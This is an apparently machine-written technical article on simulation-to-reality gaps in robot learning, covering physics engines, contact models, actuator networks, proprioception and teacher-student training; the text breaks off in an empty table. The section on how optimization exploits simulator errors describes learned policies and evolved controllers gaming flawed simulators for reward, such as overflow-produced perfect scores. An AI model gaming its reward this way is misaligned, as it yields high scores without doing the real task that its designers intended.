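# Simulation-to-reality gaps in AI for physical and embodied tasks

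## What the gap between simulation and reality is

A simulator is a program that computes how a body and its surroundings change in response to actions. Engineers use simulators to train and test AI systems that will later act in the physical world, such as walking robots, exoskeletons, surgical machines and self-driving cars. Every simulator simplifies the real world, and engineers call the difference between the two the reality gap. Because of this gap, a machine that does well in simulation may do worse in the real world or fail outright.

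Engineers use a simulator to train a policy, the learned rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. The policy is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, a reward function scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions followed by high reward more likely. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with twelve motorized joints that receives new joint commands 50 times a second. Each run simulated 4,096 robots at once, each taking 100 steps between policy adjustments. Over 500 adjustments, this came to about 205 million steps. A single real robot would have to walk continuously for 47 days to take that many steps, but a 2017 laptop completed the run in less than three hours.

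Cost and safety, like speed, favor simulation. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) attributes the field's reliance on simulators to scarce real-world data and the consequences of harmful actions. A real robot also wears down and breaks when it tries out bad movements. Simulation makes experiments repeatable too, since an engineer can restore exactly the same starting state and change one thing. Simulated trials can far outnumber real ones. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) taught a robot arm to insert pegs and mount gears, running 265,000 simulated trials and 600 real ones.

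*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes an advantage that real trials keep over simulation. Real sensor data are noisy and incomplete, but they record the true consequences of an action, including effects that nobody has modelled, whereas simulated consequences are only as accurate as the simulator's equations.

### Reality gap and performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that people often run together. The first compares environments. Let $s$ be a state (the configuration of the robot and everything around it), $a$ an action, $T$ the rule that gives the next state, and $O$ the rule that gives the sensor readings in a state. The reality gap then consists mainly of

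$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is some measure of how far two probability distributions differ and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over situations that arise in the real world. In words: put the simulated and the real robot in the same state, send both the same command, and compare what happens next. Then compare what their sensors report.

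The second quantity compares one policy's results. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, which is the sum of its rewards with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The performance gap is

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

Two policies trained in the same simulator share its reality gap and can still have very different performance gaps.

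The formula uses an absolute value because simulators err in both directions. They usually overstate how well a policy performs in reality, but *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) documents the opposite error in widely used benchmarks for robot arms, where the policy puts an object in the right place and the simulator then ejects it. In one episode, a can went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single physics step while no part of the robot touched it, and the benchmark recorded a policy failure.

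A policy can have a small performance gap and still perform badly. Aljalbout and colleagues state the aim of sim-to-real transfer (using a policy trained wholly or partly in simulation in the real world) as minimizing $G_{\text{perf}}$, but taken literally, a robot that stands still in both simulation and reality would achieve that aim. Engineers want a high real return, and the gap matters because it indicates how far they can trust the simulated return.

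A policy can transfer well even when its simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that exact replication of the world is neither achievable nor required. One reason is that many errors do not affect the task. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static predicts the scene badly but still calculates every policy's return correctly. A policy can also correct for errors as they occur. If a foot lands lower than it would have in the simulator, the next sensor reading shows the body tilting, and a policy trained on tilted bodies will recover.

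An early experiment on a small quadruped called Minitaur suggests that controllers need both an accurate simulator and robustness to disturbances to work on a real robot. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) compared controllers trained in a basic simulator, in the same simulator with random pushes and other disturbances, and in an improved simulator with those disturbances. The best controllers from all three groups did well in simulation. On the robot, only those from the third group performed about as well as they had there, and the others did poorly.

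### Four components of the gap

The two formulas above cover physics and sensing. *Physical AI* adds two components that are easier to miss.

A dynamics gap occurs when the simulator computes the wrong next state. Either a parameter such as mass or friction has the wrong value, or the model leaves out a physical mechanism, in which case no choice of parameters will fix the error. A robot trained in such a simulator overshoots, slips or jams. Running the same commands in simulation and on the hardware exposes the error.

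The **observation gap** is the difference between simulated sensor readings and real ones. Real depth cameras miss shiny surfaces, calibration drifts, and signals arrive late. The typical symptom is that the robot carries out a correct plan in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

A gap in the **distribution of situations** arises when training does not cover the starting positions, objects and tasks that the machine encounters in reality. Even if the simulated physics were perfect, the policy would still fail, mostly in unfamiliar situations.

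One gap arises when a simulator counts an outcome as success that would be a failure in reality. For example, a program may record a peg insertion as successful because the peg reaches the right depth in its hole, even though the same insertion would not hold in a real fixture.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the gap differently, into observation, action, transition and reward. This gives errors in carrying out commands their own category but leaves none for unfamiliar situations. The labels matter little, but in practice the components need different repairs. A delayed command calls for calibration, a deformation missing from the simulation calls for a better model, and a false success calls for a new reward. An engineer cannot tell from a success rate alone which of these problems is present.

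### How small errors compound

A simulator can look excellent one step at a time and still be badly wrong about a whole run. The standard result here is the simulation lemma. It measures the error of a step by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that simulator and reality assign to any one event. If that difference is at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation, and no step earns more than a reward of $R$, then

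$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The denominator is squared because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice. If the reward at each step is at most $R$, the discounted rewards add up to at most $R/(1-\gamma)$, so a policy can lose at most that much once the simulated and real runs diverge. The runs diverge with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and discounting leaves an effective $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps at which this can happen. Multiplying the maximum loss by this probability and the effective number of steps, and by another $\gamma$ because an error first shows up in the next step, gives the bound $\gamma\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)^2$.

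If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, the highest possible return is 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two returns can differ by up to about 10. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 99, which is almost uninformative because returns between 0 and 100 can never differ by more than 100.

Part of this pessimism is an artefact of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument lets the same probability go astray again and again, although two runs that have already parted cannot part a second time. Counting each parting once, and assuming that the simulator has the rewards right, they arrive at

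$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

and prove that no smaller bound holds in general.

| Error per step ($\varepsilon$) | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

*Largest possible difference in return, for γ = 0.99 and a maximum return of 100.*

The improved figure for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is still half the maximum return, and a simple example reaches it. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright. In the simulator it never falls. In reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and cannot get up. The simulated return is 100 and the real return is about 50. At 50 commands a second, the real robot has a 63% chance of falling within two seconds.

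These worst cases are less discouraging than they look, for two reasons. Dann and colleagues prove the lemma in a form where $\varepsilon$ is an average over the situations the policy actually visits, so errors elsewhere don't count. Total variation also exaggerates small differences in physical quantities. If the simulator and reality each give one exact position, and the two positions differ even slightly, the total variation is already 1, its maximum. For continuous motion, Dann and colleagues therefore prefer measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which grow with the size of the prediction error.

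Compounding errors are easy to observe in the simulators Singh studied, which are neural networks that predict the robot's next state and then run forward on their own predictions. Networks trained to predict a single step were more accurate at that step than networks trained on their own longer predictions, but when predicting two seconds ahead, their error was 2.6 times as large.

### How optimization exploits simulator errors

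The lemma applies to a fixed policy, but training searches a huge number of policies for the one with the highest simulated return. A policy can get a high simulated return because it is good or because it benefits from a simulator error, and the return alone doesn't show which. The search therefore tends to settle on policies that benefit from simulator errors. Even an error so rare that it hardly affects average accuracy can dominate the result if a policy can trigger it repeatedly.

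Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured the gap on a four-legged robot with eight motors and a controller that had only two adjustable numbers. An optimizer searched in simulation for the gait that covered the most ground in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits travelled an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the robot, where results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 425 mm. Because the controller had only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map the whole space of gaits, with 5,500 tests in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four peaks. The real one seemed to have a single important peak, which overlapped with only one of the four. The optimizer could therefore settle on a gait that worked only in simulation, mostly because the simulator handled slipping feet poorly.

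The same map also illustrates why transfer is possible. The simulator was wrong over much of the space, but it was right in a small region that contained useful gaits. In that region, where the peaks overlapped, many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both simulation and reality, which is about as good as gaits tuned by hand.

More powerful training methods have not removed the problem. Singh rebuilt a published learned simulator and trained policies in three of the rebuilt versions. These policies had simulated returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the original. When tested in a separate physics model, the policy from the original fell in 10% of its episodes, while the other three fell in all 80 of theirs. The rebuilt simulators were trained on 10,000 recorded moments of walking, none of which included a fall, so they almost never predicted one. Policies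 trained in them therefore lost little or no reward for movements that would make a real body fall. The test used a simulator in place of a real robot, so the result is evidence about the mechanism more than about how real robots perform.

Engineers can sometimes detect the exploit and withhold the reward, but only if they know which error to look for. In Tang and colleagues' peg-insertion work, simulated parts could pass slightly through each other, which made insertion too easy. The researchers discarded every training episode in which the parts overlapped by more than 1 mm and reduced the reward in the rest according to the overlap. Success in simulation rose from below 40% to at least 85%, even when they counted only insertions with almost no overlap.

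### Early warnings

Researchers in evolutionary robotics encountered the gap between simulation and reality in the 1990s. They bred controllers by scoring a population of candidates, copying the best with random changes, and repeating the process. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, warned in 1992 that programs that worked on simulated robots would very probably fail on real ones, because simulated sensing and movement differ from the real thing. Early experiments often used physical robots, but the field later moved largely to simulation.

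*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes that had circulated among researchers about evolved systems exploiting flaws in their simulators. Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim, and some of them learned to twitch small body parts very fast. At high speed, the simulator's arithmetic errors accumulated and pushed the creatures through the water with energy that had no physical source. In another project, software meant to brake landing aircraft scored perfectly by producing forces so large that their value overflowed and registered as zero.

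In 1997, Nick Jakobi proposed a general defence, which was to hide badly simulated effects in random noise so that no controller could come to rely on them. Mouret and colleagues credit this "envelope of noise" with some success on a six-legged robot, but object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to make noisy and how. The choice took a lot of trial and error, which people use simulators to avoid.

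Doyle's catch, a later warning from control engineering, is that simulation and rapid prototyping now let a team demonstrate almost anything if it makes the conditions ideal enough. A working system must also be robust to all the conditions the team left out. John Doyle described the background with David Alderson in 2010, and the safety researcher David Woods presented the idea as Doyle's catch in 2016. Better simulated physics alone does not solve the problem, because it also arises when a real robot is filmed in a tidy laboratory.

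## Contact, friction and motors

A simulator's physics engine computes motion. Most robot simulations treat every part as a rigid body, a solid that never bends, and advance time in small steps. In the robot benchmarks collected in *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a step lasts between 1 millisecond and a sixtieth of a second. With 1 ms steps, the engine runs 20 steps for each command from a policy that issues 50 commands a second.

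### One step of a physics engine

At the start of a step, the engine has the position and velocity of every joint and object, along with the torques (turning forces) from the motors. It calculates how everything would move if nothing touched. Collision detection then finds the places where bodies meet, a solver computes the forces there, and the engine updates the velocities and positions. One equation ties these stages together:

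$$M(q)\,\ddot q + b(q,\dot q) = u + J^{\top} f$$

Here $q$ lists the positions of joints and objects, $M$ holds their masses and inertias, $b$ collects gravity and the effects of rotation, and $u$ is the motor torques. The contact forces $f$ are the difficult term, and $J^{\top}$ converts them into their effect on each joint. Without contact the calculation is fast, taking a few microseconds for a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom according to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023). It's also accurate if the masses are right and the parts are rigid, although Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real links and frames bend and vibrate under load.

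Collision detection first simplifies the shapes. A real fingertip presses on an object over a patch of skin or rubber, but the physics engine usually reduces the contact to a few points, each with a direction and a distance. The fastest algorithms work only on convex shapes, so engineers split a hollow object such as a basket into convex pieces that roughly fit it. Sharp edges are especially hard to handle. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, in which no method gave correct contacts in every test.

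The solver then looks for forces that obey two rules. Let $d$ be the gap between two surfaces, $f_n$ the force pushing them apart and $f_t$ the friction force along the surface. Then

$$d \ge 0,\quad f_n \ge 0,\quad d\,f_n = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|f_t\| \le \mu f_n$$

Bodies cannot overlap, and they push on each other only when they touch. Friction can't exceed the pushing force times the friction coefficient $\mu$. Below that limit the contact sticks. If the contact slides, friction equals the limit and opposes the motion. These rules describe how contacts behave but don't explain why. Real friction comes from microscopic bumps that deform and interlock, which Beker and colleagues consider intractable to simulate at the scale of a robot.

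Finally, the engine multiplies the acceleration by the length of the time step, adds the result to the velocity, and uses the new velocity to update the position. Because the engine computes positions only once per step, bodies can end a step slightly inside each other, and the engine then has to push them apart.

This correction threw the can out of its basket in the previous section. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* traces the fault to PhysX 5.3.1, the physics engine used by that benchmark. PhysX treated very small triangles in the thin basket wall as if they had no area, and reported an overlap of about 2 cm between shapes that were typically 15 mm apart. It then removed the whole overlap in one 4 ms step, which takes a speed of about 5 m/s. In a test from 300 starting poses, PhysX threw the can out 91% of the time. MuJoCo, an engine that spreads such corrections over several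 steps, did so 5% of the time. PhysX 5.4.0 has a much smaller threshold for ignoring triangles, and when the researchers retested 20 of the false contacts with that threshold, none recurred.

### Shortcuts in the contact solver

The two contact rules are easy to write down but hard to solve, because each contact force depends on all the others and the solver must also determine which contacts will slide. Beker and colleagues note that nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for the exact problem in its usual form. Engines therefore simplify the problem, and each simplification causes a recognizable error.

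Some physics engines simplify the friction limit. Friction should have the same maximum in every direction, so the permitted forces along the surface fill a circle. The circle widens as the pushing force increases, forming a cone. Le Lidec and colleagues list ODE, Bullet, PhysX and DART among the engines that replace the circle with a square, and the cone with a pyramid. A square that encloses the circle allows 41% more friction at its corners, and the solver tends to push friction towards those corners. When the researchers tried to slide a simulated cube in a straight line, it drifted sideways.

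The robotics engines MuJoCo and Drake keep the round friction cone but drop the term that allows an object to slide without separating from the surface, so sliding objects rise. The height is roughly the time step times the friction coefficient $\mu$ times the sliding speed. For $\mu = 0.3$ and a speed of 1 m/s, the object rises about 0.3 mm with a 1 ms step and 5 mm with a 1/60 s step. In Le Lidec and colleagues' tests, the sliding cube bounced and lost energy at the wrong rate. They add that researchers still disagree about whether this matters for robots. RaiSim, another robotics engine, prevents the lift-off, but its friction no longer points exactly against the motion, so sliding objects lose too little energy.

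MuJoCo and Drake also make contacts slightly soft, which guarantees that every step has exactly one solution but loses static friction. Beker and colleagues give the example of a pen held upright between two fingers, which creeps downward in a softened simulation however hard the fingers squeeze. Some benchmarks get around unreliable grips by helping the gripper hold the object, as the household simulator OmniGibson does with its assisted grasping. A policy trained that way gets little training in holding objects.

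Solvers that handle contacts one at a time need little computation, and engineers can stop them early, but they also converge slowly when a heavy object rests on a light one. When Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, these solvers ran out of iterations before they found forces that satisfied the contact rules. Methods that treat all contacts together handled this case.

### A sliding block

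Suppose a robot has to push a block so that it slides across a table and stops on a mark. After the push, the only horizontal force on the block is friction, $\mu m g$, where $m$ is its mass and $g$ is gravity. The block slows at a rate of $\mu g$, and a block released at speed $v$ travels

$$s = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

The mass cancels out. At 1 m/s the block slides 17 cm if $\mu = 0.3$ and 10 cm if $\mu = 0.5$. A policy trained with the lower value would leave the block 7 cm short on the rougher surface, even if everything else in the simulator were perfect. The block would have needed a release speed of 1.3 m/s to cover the full distance. The table compares the effect of this error with those of some others.

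| What differs | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing (μ = 0.3, released at 1 m/s) | 17.0 cm |
| Friction coefficient is 0.5 | 10.2 cm |
| Square friction limit, block slides along the diagonal | 12.0 cm |
| Release speed is 10% higher | 20.6 cm |
| Time step of 1 ms | 16.9 cm |
| Time step of 1/60 s | 16.2 cm |

*Calculated from the formula and, for the time steps, from the update rule described above.*

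A finer time step reduces the error by less than a centimetre here, while a wrong friction coefficient adds seven centimetres. Measuring friction would help, but $\mu$ isn't really constant. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real friction changes with sliding speed and that surfaces vary from place to place, and debris changes it further.

### How accurate are current engines?

*ComFree-Sim* (2026) traces many of these shortcuts to the engines' origins. Developers built ODE, Bullet and PhysX mainly for games and animation, where motion only has to look right. Roboticists now use these engines as well as MuJoCo, often on graphics processors that run thousands of simulations at once. NVIDIA's Isaac Sim uses PhysX, and MJX and MJWarp are versions of MuJoCo for graphics processors.

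Comparisons with real measurements are more informative than a physics engine's pedigree. For *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used millimetre-precision motion capture to record about 1,560 real trials, including cubes sliding down slopes, balls bouncing, cloth fluttering and foam blocks twisting. They also measured the materials' friction, bounciness and stiffness. They then used these values to rebuild 14 of their 22 types of experiment in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, and compared the simulated motion with the average real motion.

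No engine was accurate in every test. The largest errors came in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and the deformation of solid foam. The engines were given measured material properties, so a badly guessed friction coefficient probably doesn't explain the worst of these errors. Untuned settings may explain some of them, because Wang and colleagues left all other settings at their defaults to test the engines as users receive them. An engineer could probably get better results on a particular task by tuning an engine for it.

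Agreement between physics engines is weaker evidence of accuracy when the engines share contact rules. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) replays recorded robot commands in MuJoCo, Newton and PhysX and compares the resulting object motion with reality. The test is demanding because the simulated gripper has to hold each object through contact alone. Newton runs MJWarp in this test, so it uses the same contact rules as MuJoCo, while PhysX has its own. MuJoCo and Newton can therefore easily agree and both be wrong.

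### Why walking transfers more easily than manipulation

According to *Physical AI*, walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots if engineers vary the simulated physics and model the motors well. Manipulation policies usually still need some data from real robots.

Much of the difference comes from how each task depends on friction. A planted foot only needs enough friction to stay in place. If a gait needs a sideways force equal to 0.3 of the load on the foot, floors with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.8$ produce the same motion. The sliding block, by contrast, stops in a different place whenever $\mu$ changes. Solver errors also matter less for walking. Beker and colleagues show that the term MuJoCo and Drake drop has no effect on contacts that stick. A foot that creeps slightly is lifted and placed again at the next step, while a held object keeps creeping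 until the robot puts it down. Walking loses this advantage when feet slip, which is why the simulated gaits failed in the four-legged robot experiment by Mouret and colleagues.

A walking policy can also make up for a bad step with the next one, but a robot can't correct the motion of a sliding block after letting go of it. The object that matters most in walking is the robot's own body, whose dimensions and masses its builders know, while a robot arm must handle whatever objects people put in front of it.

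Inserting a tightly fitting peg tolerates much less position error than walking, where a foot can often land a few centimetres off target. *Physical AI* warns that soft contacts can let a simulated part slide into a hole where the real part would jam. The same monograph treats rigid-body physics as adequate for picking up and placing rigid objects, so manipulation gets hard when success depends on the details of contact. A simple check is to replay successful simulated runs with a smaller time step or slightly different contact settings, and discard any that stop working.

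Rope, cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a towel can fold anywhere, so a simulator has to track many points on it. The towel touches itself as well as the table, and each fold creates new contacts. The simulator also needs more material measurements, because cloth resists stretching, shearing and bending by different amounts. Engineers have not settled on one way to simulate these materials. The three engines that Wang and colleagues tested used three different methods for cloth and another three for foam. Some methods guarantee that soft bodies never pass through each other. *Physical AI* points out that this guarantee does not provide the stiffness or friction of a particular sponge, which somebody still has to measure.

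Liquids split, merge and splash, so the number of separate bodies changes. Aljalbout and colleagues add that some flows are chaotic, meaning tiny initial differences grow until the outcomes no longer resemble each other. Wang and colleagues left fluids out of their tests.

### From command to torque

The torque $u$ in the equation of motion is also uncertain. In the simplest simulation, a motor immediately delivers exactly the torque the policy commands. On a real robot, several things happen between the command and the movement.

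Many policies don't request a torque at all. They output a target angle for each joint, and a low-level controller on the robot turns it into a torque, typically with a rule such as

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

where $k_p$ sets how strongly the joint pulls towards its target and $k_d$ how strongly it resists moving. This controller often runs in the manufacturer's software, which may contain filters and safety limits that the user can't see. If the simulator has a different $k_p$, the same command produces a different movement.

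Delay causes larger position errors at high speed. A joint turning at 400 degrees per second moves 4 degrees in 10 ms, so a policy trained without delay acts on an outdated position. Gears add backlash, a small amount of play between the teeth. When the motor reverses, it turns freely for a moment before the joint follows, which can make a robot shake around its target. Motors also saturate, meaning they cannot exceed a maximum torque whatever the command. That maximum falls as the battery drains.

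Engineers can measure some of these effects, such as a fixed delay or a torque limit, and add them to the simulator one by one. This works less well when friction, springs and control software interact, because the torque then depends on the joint's recent history as well as its present state.

### Replacing the motor model with a network

Each joint of the quadruped robot ANYmal contains a spring between the motor and the leg, and sensors that measure the torque. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the measured torque from recent joint readings and commands, as described in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). During training in simulation, the policy's commands went into this network, and its predicted torques drove an ordinary rigid-body engine. Policies for walking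 and for getting up after a fall then worked on the real robot without further training. Other quadruped researchers adopted the method, and a later team applied it to the hydraulics of an excavator.

The approach depends on torque measurements, which many robots cannot provide. In April 2026, Schneider and colleagues removed that requirement on a robot that is much harder to model. Their arm, PAMY2, has four joints. Two artificial muscles, which contract under air pressure, pull each joint in opposite directions through tendons. The tendons run through the arm, so their friction changes with its posture. The muscles' response also depends on how they have just moved and on temperature.

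The researchers first recorded 2,500 random movements of two seconds each, about 1.4 hours in total. Their network receives a short history of joint positions and commands and outputs a torque for each joint. They had no measured torque to compare it with, so they fed the output into a rigid-body simulation of the arm, computed where the joints would be 2 ms later, and adjusted the network to bring that position closer to the recorded one. An error in torque, $e_\tau$, leads to an error in position, $e_q$, one step later:

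$$e_q = (\Delta t)^2\, M^{-1} e_\tau$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. Because of the factor $M^{-1}$, the same torque error moves a light part of the arm further than a heavy one, and errors at different joints can add up or cancel. Training on position accounts for this. Schneider and colleagues also trained a version on torques calculated backwards from the recorded motion. The position-trained network had 6% less error than this version after one step and 32% less after a second. A conventional model of the muscles and tendons, with 37 parameters fitted to the same data, was substantially less accurate than the position-trained network.

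To keep policies from exploiting one network's errors, Schneider and colleagues trained five networks and picked one at random at each simulation step. They also reduced the reward wherever the five disagreed, and penalized abrupt changes in command. The policies learned three tasks: moving the joints to within an average of 2 degrees of a target, swinging a ball on a string into a cup, and returning table tennis balls. The team tested each task 100 times on the real arm, and all three transferred. At table tennis, the policy matched one that an earlier team had trained on the real robot, with far less real data. For the reaching task, 33 minutes of recordings were enough.

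However, the more accurate simulator improved performance only at table tennis, where a small error in the angle of the racket sends the ball far off course. The version trained on calculated torques did about as well at reaching and at catching the ball. Performance dropped in all three tasks when the researchers weakened the penalty on abrupt commands, probably because the networks had learned from recordings of mostly smooth movements and predicted jerky ones poorly.

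The same limit applies to loads and collisions. Although the recordings showed the arm moving freely, the policy coped with a 54 g ball swinging from a 107 g end piece. Schneider and colleagues expect much heavier loads to need new recordings. Tasks with a lot of contact may need recordings that include contact. But when the arm presses against something, its motion depends on both the muscles and the contact force, and separating the two would take a very accurate contact model.

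## Proprioception and touch

Schneider and colleagues fitted their model of artificial muscles to recorded joint positions, so the model could be no more accurate than the sensors that measured them. Such sensors give a robot proprioception, the sense of its own position, movement and force. Proprioception has errors and delays in both people and robots, but simulators usually treat it as nearly perfect.

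### Human proprioception

Human position sense comes mainly from muscle spindles, organs among the fibres of a muscle that fire faster as it lengthens. Golgi tendon organs, where muscle meets tendon, measure force and respond even to small contractions. Marasco and de Nooij (2022), in *Proprioception*, also include skin receptors, which respond as the skin stretches over a moving joint, and joint receptors, which fire mainly near the end of the joint's range. Physiologists no longer consider joint receptors the main position sensors. Patients keep their position sense after a total hip replacement, which removes the joint capsule containing these receptors, as *Exploring the proprioceptive potential of joint receptors using a biomimetic robotic joint* recounts.

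Human position sense is only moderately accurate. *A reassessment of the role of joint receptors in human position sense* (Proske, 2023) describes an experiment in which ten people pointed to where they thought their hidden forearm was. Over most of the range, they judged the arm to be about 10° straighter than it was. The error shrank to about 2° when the arm was almost fully extended, which Proske attributes to joint receptors adding their signal there. Signals from muscle spindles also depend on the muscle's previous movement, because a recent shortening can leave slack in the spindle and lower its firing rate. Vibrating a tendon at 70 to 115 Hz makes a motionless limb seem to move, sometimes into anatomically impossible positions.

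The signals also take time. According to *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*, a spinal reflex in the arm begins 20 to 25 ms after a muscle is stretched. A slower reflex that involves the brain begins at 50 ms, and voluntary correction takes about 100 ms. Marasco and de Nooij write that the cerebellum seems to predict the body's movement from copies of the motor commands and compare the prediction with the feedback, which is likely one way the body copes with these delays.

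Overlap between the senses also helps. Proske cites patients whose hereditary neuropathy probably leaves their limb muscles without spindles. They located their forearms as accurately as healthy people did, perhaps because skin receptors had taken over. Their position sense was poor at the knee, but it improved when researchers stuck elastic tape across the joint, which may have strengthened the signal from the skin. *Proprioceptors in extraocular muscles* notes that losing proprioception altogether severely disrupts standing, walking and reaching for a cup.

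### Robot sensors and their simulated versions

A robot's encoders measure the angle of each joint or motor shaft. An inertial measurement unit in the body contains gyroscopes, which measure rotation speed, and accelerometers. Some robots have torque sensors in their joints, while others estimate torque from the motor current. A simple model of a joint reading is

$$y_t = q_{t-\delta} + b_t + \varepsilon_t$$

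The reading $y_t$ is the true position $q$ a short time $\delta$ earlier, plus an offset $b_t$ that persists or drifts, plus random noise $\varepsilon_t$ that is new each time. In the simplest simulations, $\delta$ and $b_t$ are zero, and $\varepsilon_t$ is zero or Gaussian with fixed variance. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real sensor noise is often not Gaussian, varies with motion and temperature, and is correlated over time.

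Independent noise is the least harmful of these errors because a policy can average it out. If each reading has an independent error of about 1°, the average of 100 readings is off by about 0.1°. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset. In a gyroscope, a constant offset causes a growing error because the robot adds up rotation speeds to estimate its orientation. An offset of 0.1° per second produces an error of 6° after a minute. Training with only Gaussian noise does not reward a policy for handling either problem.

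Other errors come from movement that the sensor cannot measure. An encoder on a motor shaft does not detect play in the gears or stretch in a cable, and no joint encoder detects bending in a link. If a 50 cm arm bends by 1° at its base, the tip moves almost 9 mm, but the encoder reading stays the same.

Engineers usually have to add effects such as sensor noise and delay to a simulator themselves. MuJoCo removed its built-in sensor noise in April 2024, partly because its developers knew of nobody who used it, so users now have to add their own. It gained adjustable delays for sensors and actuators only in February 2026. mjlab, a training framework built on MuJoCo, gives every sensor zero delay by default, according to its guide *Observation History and Delay*. The guide's sample settings delay a camera by 40 to 60 ms but do not delay the joint encoders. Delays in mjlab must be whole control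 steps, which last 20 ms at 50 commands a second, so an engineer can approximate a 45 ms delay only by mixing delays of 40 and 60 ms.

Some tools can simulate sensor errors other than random noise. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.utils.noise.noise_cfg* includes a constant offset, and *sdf::SDF_VERSION_NAMESPACE::Noise Class Reference*, which documents the format used by Gazebo, another robot simulator, lists settings for an offset that drifts slowly. The engineer still needs to know how large the real offset is and how fast it drifts.

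### Walking without vision

Four-legged robots can cross difficult terrain with imperfect proprioception. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues published a walking policy for ANYmal that used no camera or laser scanner. They trained it entirely in simulation, on rigid ground, but the real robot crossed mud, snow and loose rubble, and pushed through thick vegetation and running water.

Lee and colleagues used teacher-student training. Reinforcement learning first trains a teacher policy that receives information only a simulator can supply, such as the shape of the ground around each foot, the friction and the contact forces. The teacher learns quickly because it doesn't have to infer the terrain, but it can't run on a real robot, which lacks this information. A second network, the student, receives only a recent history of readings from the robot's own sensors. As the student walks in simulation,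 the training algorithm compares its command at each time step with the one the teacher would have given and adjusts the student to reduce the difference. Lee and colleagues also trained the student to reproduce the teacher's internal summary of the terrain.

If the algorithm minimizes the squared difference between the commands, the best possible student is

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[a^{*} \mid h\big]$$

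where $h$ is the history of sensor readings and $a^{*}$ is the teacher's command. In words, the student gives the average of the commands that the teacher would give on all the terrains consistent with that history. If the history pins down the terrain, the student does as well as the teacher. If two very different terrains would have produced the same readings, the student's command is a compromise that may suit neither.

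A walking robot's recent joint readings usually contain enough information to tell what its feet have encountered. When a foot hits a step, it stops early and the leg's joints fall short of their targets. When a foot slips, it moves further than it should. A single reading might fit several explanations, but a second or two of readings rules most of them out. Small sensor errors matter little here because hitting a step 10 cm early changes the readings much more than a 1° offset does.

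However, a blind robot has to touch an obstacle before it can react, which limits its speed. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues gave ANYmal a map of the terrain from its cameras or laser scanners, and trained the student to fall back on proprioception when the map was unreliable, as it is in deep snow or tall grass. The robot finished an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. Aljalbout and colleagues report that training in simulation has more recently worked for two-legged robots too. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied teacher-student training to a surgical robot in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, and they write that the method has also spread to humanoids and robot arms.

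### Cable-driven surgical arms

The da Vinci surgical robot moves its instruments with cables that stretch, and its joints have some play, so the joint readings give an inaccurate position for the instrument's tip. In June 2026, Yan and colleagues demonstrated this on a research version of the robot. A person operated the arm remotely to pick up a peg and place it on a vertical stick. The robot then replayed the recorded path using its own joint readings, first in the original place and then with the whole task shifted sideways.

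| Shift of the task | Replay from joint readings | Policy with vision |
|---|---|---|
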